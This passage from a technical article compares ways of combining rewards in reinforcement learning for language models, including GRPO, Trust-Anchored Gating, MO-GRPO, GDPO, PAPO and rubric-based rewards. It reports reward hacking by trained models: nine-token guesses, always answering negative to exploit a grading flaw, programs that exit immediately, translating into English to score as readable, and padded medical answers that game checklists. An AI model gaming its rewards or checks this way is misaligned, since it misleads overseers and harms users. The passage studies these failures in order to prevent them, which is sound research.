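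In the proof, guessing and working out the answer are equally likely to earn both points. When they don't, a guess always earns one point, while working earns one only with probability ρ. A higher reward never lowers an answer's GRPO score, so guesses score higher on average.

Guessing can take over slowly. In one calculation, the program started out working out the answer 45% of the time and guessing 5% of the time. Working out the answer became more common at first, and guessing reached 99% only after about 10,000 updates. With other settings, it took a million updates.

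The theorem also holds for exact gradient ascent on the average sum, so GRPO isn't the cause. Guessing scores highest on the sum, which is a mistake only if the engineer would rank it lower. When ρ is 0.9, an engineer who values correctness more than about 1.1 times as much as brevity should prefer working the problem out.

A KL penalty could change the outcome, depending on its coefficient β. If the reference model works through the problem nine times as often as it guesses, and guessing earns 0.09 more reward on average, training barely changes those odds at a β of 1. At a β of 0.01, guessing becomes 900 times as likely as working through the problem.

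### Nine-token answers

Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B on hard maths problems and gave a point for answers under 200 tokens. Their main measure, pass@4, is the share of new problems for which at least one of four attempts is correct.

| Training reward | 1.7B, pass@4 | 1.7B, tokens | 4B, pass@4 | 4B, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.140 | 479 | 0.076 | 497 |
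| Correctness only | 0.481 | 328 | 0.634 | 310 |
| Sum | 0.138 | 9 | 0.220 | 9 |
| 0.9 × correctness + 0.1 × brevity | 0.202 | 40 | 0.213 | 9 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.142 | 9 | 0.219 | 9 |
| Trust-Anchored Gating | 0.453 | 220 | 0.581 | 175 |

The models trained on the sum filled in an answer template with a guess and showed no reasoning. The untrained models probably scored low because the 512-token limit cut off many of their answers. That would also explain why the 4B model scored higher after training, even though it had learned to guess.

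The theorem explains only part of this collapse because it omits a fourth option, reasoning for 150 tokens and then answering. The 4B model trained on the sum always gave short answers and was right 20.7% of the time, averaging 1.207 points. The model trained with Trust-Anchored Gating, described below, gave short, correct answers 33.2% of the time. If its other answers had been short guesses, it would have averaged at least 1.33 points. Nine-token guessing was therefore not the best policy even for the sum, but training got stuck there.

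The same is true of the minimum rule, which gives a point only for answers that are both short and correct. The theorem doesn't cover this rule because a short wrong answer earns nothing. Yet the 4B model trained on it gave short, correct answers 20.5% of the time, compared with 33.2% under another reward. Long correct answers also earned nothing, so the rule gave no incentive to keep reasoning while the model learned to be brief.

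In a second test, the auxiliary reward was a deliberate grading flaw that gave a point for any negative final answer. Only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. After training on the sum of the rewards, both models gave negative answers almost every time, with pass@4 at 0.026 and 0.041. Training with the minimum rule also collapsed on the 4B model, but on the 1.7B model pass@4 stalled at 0.387.

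### Smaller weights and KL penalties

Giving the auxiliary reward less weight did not reliably prevent the collapse into negative answers. A weight of 0.1 prevented it on the 4B model, but on the 1.7B model every weight from 0.1 to 0.5 eventually led to collapse.

Small weights are unreliable under GRPO because it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four answers to a hard problem are all wrong and one is short. With a brevity weight of 0.1, their rewards are 0.1, 0, 0 and 0. GRPO gives the short answer a score of +1.73, and would give it the same score with a weight of 1 or 0.001. Brevity therefore gets full credit on the problems where the model most needs to learn to reason.

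Dr.GRPO, a variant that skips the division, would preserve the weight's effect. In the simplified model, it favours working whenever the ratio of the brevity weight to the correctness weight is below ρ. But the language-model experiments used it with equal weights, and it collapsed on both Qwen models. Using a small brevity weight without the division would be a natural next test.

Li and colleagues also added a KL penalty to the sum, at two strengths. With β at 0.01, the models still collapsed into short guesses. With β at 1, they hardly learned anything. Their accuracy on a single attempt was 0.073 and 0.054, barely above the 0.068 and 0.049 before training and far below the 0.310 and 0.503 after training on correctness alone. The two strengths differ by a factor of 100, so a value between them might have worked better.

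### Programs and other models

The problem also appeared in programming. The primary reward was for passing every test, and the auxiliary reward was for running in under 60 milliseconds. Training on the sum of the two rewards lowered pass@4 from 0.176 to 0.096 for the 1.7B model and from 0.459 to 0.350 for the 4B model. Training on correctness alone raised it to 0.325 and 0.593. When the time limit was 3 milliseconds, which no correct program met, the models learned to write programs that exited immediately. Their pass@4 fell to 0.000 and 0.108.

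Two models were exceptions. Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the sum of the correctness reward and a point for answers under 128 tokens, learned to reason within the limit. Runs that did this kept an accuracy between 0.55 and 0.62, compared with 0.766 when training on correctness alone. Qwen3-30B-A3B, with a limit of 512 tokens, collapsed early, recovered, and then oscillated until it finished at 0.579, compared with 0.708. On the negative-answer test, the same model matched correctness-only training for most of the run and then fell to 0.044.

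### What GRPO does to the temperature

If we treat rewards as likelihoods, β sets how much evidence one point of reward provides. GRPO divides each reward by a standard deviation that depends on the prompt and the current policy, so a point no longer provides a fixed amount of evidence.

Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, works this out for a single right-or-wrong reward with the usual KL penalty and a policy that reaches the optimum in every round. If the previous round's policy was correct with probability p, then

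new odds of success = reference odds × exp(1 / (β × √(p(1 − p))))

The square root is the reward's standard deviation, so the effective temperature is β times this deviation. With β at 1, a correct answer's odds rise by a factor of 7.4 if the policy is right half the time, and by a factor of about 23,000 if it is right 1% of the time.

The factor also changes as the policy learns. Suppose the reference is right 10% of the time and β is 1. The success rate jumps to 76% in the first round, drops to 53% in the second, and settles at 45%. The ordinary target distribution would be right 23% of the time. Mroueh proves that the final success rate is always above the reference's, so the procedure improves the model. But the model approaches a different distribution from the one β seems to specify.

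Vojnovic and Yun find the same effective temperature with the penalty GRPO actually uses. For a question with two possible answers and a large group, they show that the better answer ends up with a probability of at least 1/(1 + β²). At a β of 0.04, the default in one popular software library at the time, this minimum is 99.8%. Neither the size of the reward gap nor the reference model affects this, provided the reference model gives the better answer some chance.

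With two rewards, the strength of each also depends on the other. Suppose half the answers are correct, half are short, and the two are unrelated. With β at 1, rewarding only correctness would multiply a correct answer's odds by 7.4 in one round. Adding a reward for brevity increases the standard deviation of the total reward, so correctness multiplies the odds by only 4.1. Once every answer is short, the factor returns to 7.4. If these factors were likelihoods, measuring an answer's length would weaken the evidence that it is correct, even though the two are unrelated.

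Within one group, GRPO divides both rewards by the same number, so adding them still multiplies their exponentials. But the scale is no longer the same across prompts or over time. Most of Li and colleagues' runs also had no KL penalty, so they had no prior and no posterior to approximate.

### When a logical AND becomes a sum

The log-sigmoid rule comes from a logical AND, but when every reward is either 0 or 1, it gives the same GRPO updates as adding the rewards. Li and colleagues' log-sigmoid runs therefore collapsed, as the runs that used the sum did. In their version of the rule, each satisfied reward contributes log σ(2), or −0.13, and each unsatisfied one contributes log σ(−2), or −2.13.

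Those numbers imply that an answer the checker marks wrong still has a 12% chance of being correct, and that a long answer has the same chance of being acceptably brief. With a reliable checker, the first probability should be much closer to zero, and the second should be higher because many users would accept a long answer. If the chances were 0.1% and 50%, and earning either reward made success on that criterion nearly certain, correctness would be worth about 6.9 points and brevity 0.7. A carefully chosen likelihood would therefore have given correctness more weight than brevity. But GRPO would still give brevity full credit whenever every answer in the group was wrong.

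### Paying for brevity only when the answer is right

Trust-Anchored Gating (TAG), Li and colleagues' remedy, makes one reward the anchor and gives credit for the others only when an answer satisfies it. With correctness as the anchor, the reward is

correctness × (1 + λ × brevity) / (1 + λ)

With λ at 1, a wrong answer scores 0, a long correct one 0.5 and a short correct one 1. In the earlier example, guessing now averages 0.10 and working averages 0.505. Li and colleagues prove that, in their simplified model, training leads the model to work rather than guess for any starting point and any positive λ, as long as working sometimes succeeds.

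In the maths experiments, TAG made answers 33% and 44% shorter than correctness-only training did, but lowered pass@4 by 3 and 5 percentage points. It matched correctness-only training on the negative-answer test, and in programming it kept accuracy while making programs somewhat faster. The 1.7B model's accuracy stayed between 0.254 and 0.282 as λ varied from 0.25 to 4. One reason is that λ has no effect in a group with only two distinct rewards, because GRPO rescales the gap between them to the same size whatever λ is.

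Rewarding brevity can still reduce accuracy under TAG. About 39% of the 1.7B model's answers were short and wrong, although such answers received no reward. A model can't predict which of its short attempts will be correct. On the two Llama models, TAG's accuracy with the brevity reward was 0.657 and 0.627, well below the 0.766 from correctness-only training.

Like the helpfulness × safety reward used for GPT-5, TAG multiplies the rewards, not their exponentials, so wrong answers would keep some probability under a KL penalty. With β at 1, brevity would multiply a correct answer's weight by 1.65 and leave a wrong answer's weight unchanged. If the rewards were added instead, brevity would multiply both weights by the same factor. The two rewards therefore don't count as independent evidence under TAG, which is the purpose of the gate.

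### Choosing the anchor

If nobody knows which reward to trust, Li and colleagues suggest training a separate copy of the model on each reward for 300 steps. The anchor is the reward whose copy has moved least from the original, measured by KL(trained, original) per token. They reason that gaming a reward usually produces text the original would almost never write, and this direction of the divergence penalises such text heavily. Copies trained on the auxiliary rewards moved between 2.8 and 23 times as far as those trained on correctness, so correctness was the anchor every time. With KL(original, trained), the anchor for the 4B model would have been brevity.

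The paper acknowledges that a small change doesn't prove that a reward matters. A reward that gives every answer the same score would produce no change and win the election. The method also assumes that at least one reward has no easy shortcut and that a single reward deserves priority. An engineer training a maths tutor already knows that correctness comes first, so they could skip the election.

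### Putting every reward on the same scale

Other researchers blame differences in the rewards' scales. In *MO-GRPO*, Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model to translate English into easy-to-read Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. The readability scores varied more, so they dominated the summed reward. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words by writing in English, and one such output scored 0.99 for readability.

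MO-GRPO subtracts the group mean from each reward and divides by that reward's standard deviation before adding the rewards together. Ichihara and colleagues prove that uncorrelated rewards then have equal influence, whatever their original scales. An AI judge preferred MO-GRPO's translations to the untrained model's 69% of the time, while it preferred GRPO's to the untrained model's 36% of the time.

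*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) uses the same normalisation, then normalises again across the whole batch. The method is meant to preserve distinctions that GRPO erases. Suppose a group contains two answers, each scored by two right-or-wrong rewards.

| Worse answer earns | Better answer earns | GRPO scores | GDPO scores, before the batch step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither reward | One reward | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |
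| Neither reward | Both rewards | −0.71, +0.71 | −1.41, +1.41 |
| One reward | Both rewards | −0.71, +0.71 | −0.71, +0.71 |

GDPO gives a stronger signal when an answer is better in both ways. On a tool-calling test, a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 32.8% for accuracy and 80.7% for correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. After maths training with a 4,000-token limit, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B solved 29.4% of AIME competition problems with GDPO and 23.1% with GRPO, and it exceeded the limit less often with GDPO. But the model had solved 29.8% before this training, so GDPO mostly avoided the drop in accuracy that GRPO caused.

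If one of the two answers is correct but long and the other is short but wrong, GDPO scores both at zero, because nothing in its scoring gives correctness priority over brevity. MO-GRPO has the same weakness. In Li and colleagues' brevity test, it collapsed to nine-token answers, with pass@4 scores of 0.151 and 0.217.

Separate normalisation can make matters worse because it amplifies rare outcomes. Suppose a group has six long correct answers, one long wrong answer and one short wrong answer.

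| Answer | GRPO on the sum | MO-GRPO | GRPO with TAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and correct | +0.38 | +0.20 | +0.58 |
| Long and wrong | −2.65 | −2.11 | −1.73 |
| Short and wrong | +0.38 | +0.91 | −1.73 |

MO-GRPO gives the short wrong answer the highest score in the group. The theorem about sums doesn't cover it, because its scores depend on more than the total. In the simplified model with ρ at 0.9 and groups of eight, if η is below about 0.18, MO-GRPO can train the model to stop working through problems even when it almost always did so before. Above that value, the outcome depends on where training starts.

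He, Bi and colleagues (2026) note in *SAW* that once a model has nearly mastered one reward, the remaining differences in that reward are mostly noise, which separate normalisation inflates to the size of a real signal. They weight each reward by its standard deviation divided by its mean, which produced small gains in tool calling. This weighting might not have helped the maths models. At the start of training, 2.4% of the 1.7B model's answers were short and 6.8% were correct, so the formula would have given brevity the larger weight.

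### Gates and softer priorities

Liu and colleagues also found that lowering the weight on length to 0.75 or 0.5 made little difference. They had more success giving the length reward only to correct answers, as some earlier work had done. The correctness reward plus this conditional length reward is twice TAG's reward with λ = 1, so GRPO would make the same updates for both. The theorem and the election are therefore new in TAG, but the gate is not.

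With the conditional reward, DeepSeek-R1-7B solved 57.7% of the AIME problems under GDPO, compared with 53.3% under GRPO, and exceeded the length limit 12.3% of the time instead of 29.2%. Separate normalisation seems to help once the rewards are designed to put one goal first.

A gate also ignores differences among wrong answers, and Yuan, Diao and colleagues (2026), in *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization*, argue that some of those differences are useful. Their method, PAPO, normalises the two rewards separately to get a primary score P and an auxiliary score A. If P and A have the same sign, it adds them, with a weight α on A. If they conflict, it uses

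P × (1 − tanh(α × |A| / |P|))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1, so the auxiliary score can shrink the primary score but can't reverse its sign. With α at 1, a wrong answer with P = −1 and A = +2 scores −0.04, whereas adding P and A would give +1. PAPO then normalises the scores again, which can change a score's sign but can't rank an answer with a negative P above one with a positive P. In the group of eight, the long correct answers would score +0.45, the short wrong one −0.07 and the long wrong one −2.61.

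Yuan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B to answer correctly and to stay under 8,000 tokens. Its average accuracy across six maths tests was 53.4% before training, 59.9% after training with PAPO, 51.0% with GRPO on the sum of the two rewards, and 50.9% with GDPO. The model trained with PAPO also met the length limit most often. Some of the tests are small, and one problem on either AIME test changes that test's score by 3.3 points.

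PAPO's guarantee doesn't cover a group in which every answer is wrong. All the primary scores are then zero, and the formula counts zero as agreement, so the auxiliary score passes through in full. Small weights failed under GRPO in this same situation. An 8,000-token limit leaves plenty of room to reason, so these experiments don't show whether PAPO would resist a reward for answers under 200 tokens.

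## Scoring answers against rubrics and rules

A short program can compare a final answer with an answer key or count the answer's tokens, but it can't check whether medical advice is sound. For tasks like giving medical advice, engineers write a rubric, a list of criteria such as "tells the user to call an ambulance" or "asks about other medicines". A judge, usually another language model, decides which criteria an answer meets, and a formula combines the verdicts into one reward.

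The most common formula is a weighted average. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, write it as

reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of weights

Each verdict is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. In experiments by Gunjal and colleagues, language models wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt. Essential criteria had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and criteria about avoiding a likely mistake 0.9. The researchers also tried showing the judge the whole rubric and asking for a single score from 1 to 10. This second method did best overall on medical and science questions, although a weighted average of the verdicts is easier to interpret.

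### Penalties and vetoes

If we exponentiate the weighted average, each criterion contributes one factor to an answer's likelihood. Failing a criterion that carries a share s of the total weight multiplies the likelihood by exp(−s/β). This penalty is finite, so meeting other criteria can offset it. With the weights above, four optional criteria are together worth 1.2 and one essential criterion is worth 1.0, so an answer could leave out the ambulance and more than make up for it with four pieces of minor advice.

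A veto gives an answer a likelihood of zero. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so no finite credit elsewhere can offset it.

Dividing by the total weight also makes each criterion count for less in a longer rubric. With equal weights and β at 0.05, failing one criterion out of five divides an answer's likelihood by 55, while failing one out of twenty divides it by only 2.7. This would make sense if the twenty criteria were near-copies of one question, as when averaging several similar reward models, but it makes less sense if they are separate requirements.

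Engineers usually build a veto by multiplying the reward by zero. *CARE* (2026), for example, multiplies the rubric score by a verdict of 0 or 1 on each of several rules against gaming the reward. A verdict of 0 makes the reward zero but not the likelihood, because exp(0) is 1. With β at 0.04, a perfect answer gets about 72 billion times as much weight as a vetoed one, but a poor answer with a reward of 0.1 gets only about 12 times as much.

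A true veto also assumes that the judge never raises a false alarm. Suppose a judge flags 90% of real violations and 2% of harmless answers. A flag then multiplies the odds of a violation by 45. If only 1% of answers break the rule, 69% of flagged answers are harmless. With ten such rules and independent errors, vetoes would remove 18% of the answers that break none of them.

### Why log-odds don't add up to "all of them"

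Many judges output a score instead of a verdict. A common score is the log-odds that the answer meets the criterion, log p(Yes) − log p(No), computed from the judge's next-token probabilities. An answer may also have to meet two criteria at once, as in the logical AND of helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Answer | Log-odds | Sum of log-odds | Probability of meeting each | Probability of meeting both | Sum of log-probabilities |
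|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uneven | 20 and −1 | 19 | Nearly 100% and 27% | 27% | −1.31 |
| Even | 3 and 3 | 6 | 95% and 95% | 91% | −0.10 |

Adding the log-odds gives the uneven answer the higher total, although it probably fails the second criterion. Converting each score to a log-probability first gives the even answer the higher total, which is right if the judge's probabilities are accurate and the criteria are independent. The first rule multiplies odds and the second multiplies probabilities, as with the raw and transformed rewards for helpfulness and harmlessness.

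Adding log-odds would be correct if both scores were independent evidence about the same question and we started with even odds. For example, if two judges assess whether an answer names the right drug, a very confident judge should outweigh a doubtful one. But the criteria in a rubric are different questions, and certainty that the drug is right doesn't make the dose more likely to be right.

An engineer who instead wants answers to meet as many criteria as possible should add the probabilities, which gives 1.27 for the uneven answer and 1.91 for the even one.

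### Equal weights and unequal influence

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, show that averaging log-odds with equal weights doesn't give the criteria equal influence. They define a criterion's reward gain as the judge's average score for answers that meet it minus its average score for answers that don't. For example, a judge may score answers that mention aspirin 20 points higher on average than those that don't, but warm answers only 2 points higher than cold ones. With the small model Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains on one dataset had a mean of 22 and a standard deviation of about 9.

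These scores are also far too confident. A gap of 22 in log-odds multiplies the odds by about 3.6 billion. Yet when Fan and colleagues reduced the scores to yes or no, Mistral's yes rate was, on average, only 71 percentage points higher for answers that met a criterion than for answers that didn't, compared with 100 points for a perfect judge.

To see how the gains affect rankings, write each score as

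score = baseline + gain × met + error

where "met" is 1 or 0, and the baseline is the average score of answers that fail the criterion. For answers i and j and K criteria, the difference in reward is then exactly

R(i) − R(j) = B + G + E

B = average gain × (number i meets − number j meets) / K

G = sum of (gain − average gain) × (met by i − met by j) / K

E = sum of (error for i − error for j) / K

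B is the difference we want, because it depends only on how many criteria each answer meets. G comes from the unequal gains and E from the judge's errors. Suppose three criteria have gains of 2, 2 and 20, and the judge makes no errors. Answer i meets the first two and answer j only the third. B is 2.7 and G is −8, so the total is −5.3 and answer j scores higher despite meeting fewer criteria.

Fan and colleagues tried to fix this by using the true labels, which an engineer wouldn't normally have, to rescale each criterion's scores so that every gain equals 1, but the rankings got worse. The table shows the share of answer groups that each method ranked in exactly the right order, which is set by the number of criteria each answer meets. A tie between two answers that should differ counts as a mistake.

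| What the reward averages | Mistral-7B, PointRubric | Mistral-7B, RubricHub-6 | Qwen3.6-27B, PointRubric | Qwen3.6-27B, RubricHub-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-odds | 75.3% | 14.9% | 84.9% | 37.0% |
| Log-odds with equal gains | 70.3% | 12.4% | 79.1% | 22.0% |
| Probabilities | 74.6% | 13.5% | 85.1% | 36.1% |
| Yes-or-no verdicts | 31.4% | 2.3% | 62.8% | 17.2% |
| Log-odds capped at zero | 32.4% | 6.2% | 85.6% | 39.7% |
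| Dual-Center Clipping | 77.2% | 16.1% | 85.4% | 42.1% |

Equalising the gains removes G but can increase E, because dividing by a small gain magnifies that criterion's errors relative to the others. If errors have a standard deviation of 2, rescaling reduces it to 0.1 for a criterion with a gain of 20 but only to 1 for a criterion with a gain of 2. The judge can barely tell whether an answer meets the second criterion, yet rescaling gives its scores on both criteria the same influence. If the errors are Gaussian, a typical score for an answer that meets the criterion has a log-likelihood ratio of gain²/(2 × variance), which is 50 for the first criterion and 0.5 for the second. Some of the original imbalance was therefore justified, because it gave less influence to criteria that the judge couldn't assess well.

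### Capping the scores

Fan and colleagues' own method, Dual-Center Clipping, limits extreme scores and leaves the rest alone:

1. Collect the judge's scores for all the answers to a prompt on all the criteria.
2. Split them into a low cluster and a high cluster, choosing the split that minimises the total distance from each score to its cluster's median.
3. Raise any score below the low median to that median, and lower any score above the high median to that one.
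4. Average the results for each answer.

With this method, no single criterion can change the difference between two answers' scores by more than the distance between the medians divided by the number of criteria. It needs no labels, and it ranked more groups correctly than plain log-odds in all four settings.

Nearly all the benefit of clipping came from capping the high scores. Across the four settings, plain log-odds ordered 961 of 1,964 groups correctly, capping only the high scores raised this to 1,004, and clipping at both ends raised it to 1,007. This fits the argument for log-probabilities, which also limit how much one very high score can contribute.

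Capping log-odds at zero is a rough version of adding log-probabilities. It helped with the stronger judge, Qwen3.6-27B, but failed badly with Mistral. On PointRubric, keeping only Mistral's positive scores worked almost as well as keeping them all, so most of its useful distinctions were probably above zero, where the cap erased them. True log-probabilities would avoid exact ties but would still shrink those differences. The test also rewards counting criteria correctly, so it doesn't show which method is best when an answer must meet all of them.

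Fan and colleagues used GRPO to improve Mistral-7B's writing, with Qwen3.6-27B as the judge and 31 or 32 criteria per prompt. On a separate writing test, scored by another AI model, the average was 43.3 before training, 45.8 after training on log-odds, 48.5 with probabilities and 52.2 with clipping. Probabilities had ranked answers no better than log-odds overall, so better rankings can't explain all of these differences. GRPO also uses the sizes of the gaps between rewards, which a single extreme score can dominate.

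The gains also distort deliberately chosen weights. A criterion's influence is its weight times its gain, so a hard requirement with a weight of 3 and a gain of 5 has less influence than a style criterion with a weight of 1 and a gain of 20. Using the dataset's official weights instead of equal ones made the rankings worse in four of ten comparisons and left them unchanged in two. Weights that a small network learned from labelled data improved the rankings in nine of the ten.

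*From Constitutions to Control* (2026) starts from a rubric of 329 items and also fits its weights so that the weighted sum predicts how a model ranks answers. But the same model scores the items and ranks the answers, so the weights can reproduce its biases. *RAR^2* (2026) instead measures how reliable each criterion is by separating stable differences between answers from noise in the judge's verdicts on the same answer. This can identify criteria the judge applies inconsistently, but not those on which it makes the same mistake every time.

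### How trained models exploit a checklist

A model trained on a weighted sum of criterion scores can learn to raise its total through the criteria that are easiest to meet. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) studies this in medical advice, using Qwen3-4B trained with GRPO. It evaluates answers on coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the share of credit that answers earn on detailed checklists like those used in training. Appropriateness is judged by physician-written criteria that were not used in training, such as whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly.

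Training on the sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote "My baby has a fever", the trained model replied with almost 11,000 characters and failed both physicians' criteria for that case. Two AI judges, which saw no rubric, preferred the untrained model's medical answers in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided consistently.

The researchers had predicted this from the reward alone, by editing the untrained model's answers and measuring how their scores changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

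They then kept the wording of the criteria and changed only what counted as one scored item. In one version, they put the criteria into a few groups, and an answer earned credit for a group only if it met every criterion in it. In another, the judge read the whole list and gave one overall score. Their own method, ProRubric, also rewrites each group as a short description and adds a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's credit.

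| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Each criterion scored separately, then summed | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Same criteria, in groups that must hold together | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| Separate criteria, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Separate criteria, new weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |

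Grouping makes each criterion's value depend on the others. Suppose a group has three equally weighted criteria, and the model meets two of them 90% and 20% of the time, independently. Learning to meet the third criterion would earn one third of the group's weight under a sum, but only 0.9 × 0.2, or 18%, under grouping. If the model met its weak criterion 90% of the time too, learning to meet the third would earn 81%.

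Group scores are still added together, so a high score in one group can make up for a low score in another. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 before training, and every version in the table remained well below the untrained model on appropriateness. The results also don't show an advantage for a strict AND, since giving partial credit for each group scored 36.3, almost the same as ProRubric, and the single overall score did equally well. The results are evidence against scoring many small items separately and adding up the scores.

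The effect also depends on the task. In science, regrouping the original criteria recovered at most 3.2 points of appropriateness, while ProRubric recovered 7.5. In creative and practical writing, training on the plain sum raised appropriateness by 16 points. The AI model DeepSeek-V4-Pro did the scoring and wrote ProRubric's descriptions. Its agreement with physicians was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician.

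A judge sometimes gives credit for things an answer hasn't done, and regrouping the criteria can't fully correct this. *MetaRubric* (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.4-mini as the judge. The training reward rose while a panel of three stronger judges found that the answers satisfied less of the rubric.

Criteria can also depend on each other. An answer that names the wrong drug may still earn points for explaining clearly how to take it. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) builds a graph of these dependencies for each prompt, uses it to adjust the probability that the answer satisfies each criterion, and then takes the weighted sum. This replaces the independence assumption with explicit assumptions about which criteria depend on which.

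### From added rules to gates

OpenAI described an early system of this kind in 2024. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, break a safety policy into simple statements, such as "the answer contains a short apology" or "the answer is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true, and the total reward is

reward model's score + sum of (weight × feature)

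Some features are the probabilities of individual statements. Others are the probabilities that the answer belongs to a class, such as "ideal" or "contains disallowed content". Mu and colleagues calculate each class probability by multiplying the probabilities of the relevant statements, as for a logical AND, and rescaling across the classes. They then add the results to a reward, where they can offset one another.

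They fit the weights on synthetic answers with a known order, penalising any pair in which the better answer doesn't score at least one point higher. This makes the rules strong enough to correct the reward model's rankings on those examples, but it doesn't estimate how much evidence a broken rule provides. They also tried setting the weights by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for disallowed content. At a β of 1, that two-point gap is a factor of only 7.4, which a high score from the reward model could outweigh. Multiplying the weights by ten raises that factor to about 485 million. Hand-set weights could make answers safer than the fitted ones did, but they generally led to more refusals of harmless requests.

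In the main experiment, members of the research team judged the answers without knowing which model wrote them. With the fitted rules, 97.3% of answers were free of unsafe content, and the model avoided refusing 97.0% of the harmless requests. A model trained on human safety data scored 100% and 84.7% on the same measures. The F1 score, which combines the two measures, was 97.1 for the rules and 91.7 for the human data. A model trained only to be helpful already scored 95.8, so much of the rules' advantage came from avoiding unnecessary refusals.

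Few studies compare multiplying and adding the same scores. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, built a reward from an answer's length in hundreds of words, the share of its three-word sequences that are not repeats, and its relevance to the question. For questions with a fixed answer, they dropped length and measured similarity to a reference answer. Under the first version, a 100-word answer with no repetition and a relevance of 1 gets 3 if the scores are added and 1 if they are multiplied. A rambling 500-word answer that scores 0.5 for non-repetition and 0.2 for relevance gets 5.7 if they are added and 0.5 if they are multiplied.

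The model trained by multiplying won 37.2% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, and the one trained by adding won 36.2%. With 805 prompts, this difference could easily be chance. But multiplying led to shorter answers, averaging 165 tokens instead of 199, and kept the model's score on a separate test of following instructions at 34.9, the same as before training. Adding lowered that score to 31.4. Like the safety reward for GPT-5, this method multiplies the features themselves, not their exponentials.

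OpenAI switched from adding scores to multiplying them for GPT-5, whose reward is helpfulness × safety. Yuan and colleagues give borderline violations an intermediate safety score, which removes only part of the reward. The description of the method gives no temperature or KL penalty, so we can't calculate how much less likely a violation makes an answer under the target distribution.

*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, Huawei, 2026) uses a more detailed rule, which multiplies a weighted sum by two gates, each 0 or 1. The first gate is 0 if the answer fails any essential criterion or only partly satisfies two or more of them. The second is 0 if the answer repeats itself endlessly or mixes languages. Additional criteria can therefore raise the score of an acceptable answer but not of one that fails either gate, much as in gating on correctness. *V-Rubrics*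 (2026) also uses a gate, which cancels the credit for both the final answer and the rubric when a mistake of a listed kind is confirmed.

Yu and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, a model that answers questions about images, on three datasets. Compared with rewarding only a checkable final answer, their method raised the average score on 15 tests from 76.4 to 77.7, from 76.4 to 78.1 and from 77.4 to 78.2. The method also changes how answers are presented to the judge and scored, so these gains can't be credited to the gates alone. They trained without a KL penalty, and a closed gate only gives an answer the lowest reward in its group. If every answer fails, they all get zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.
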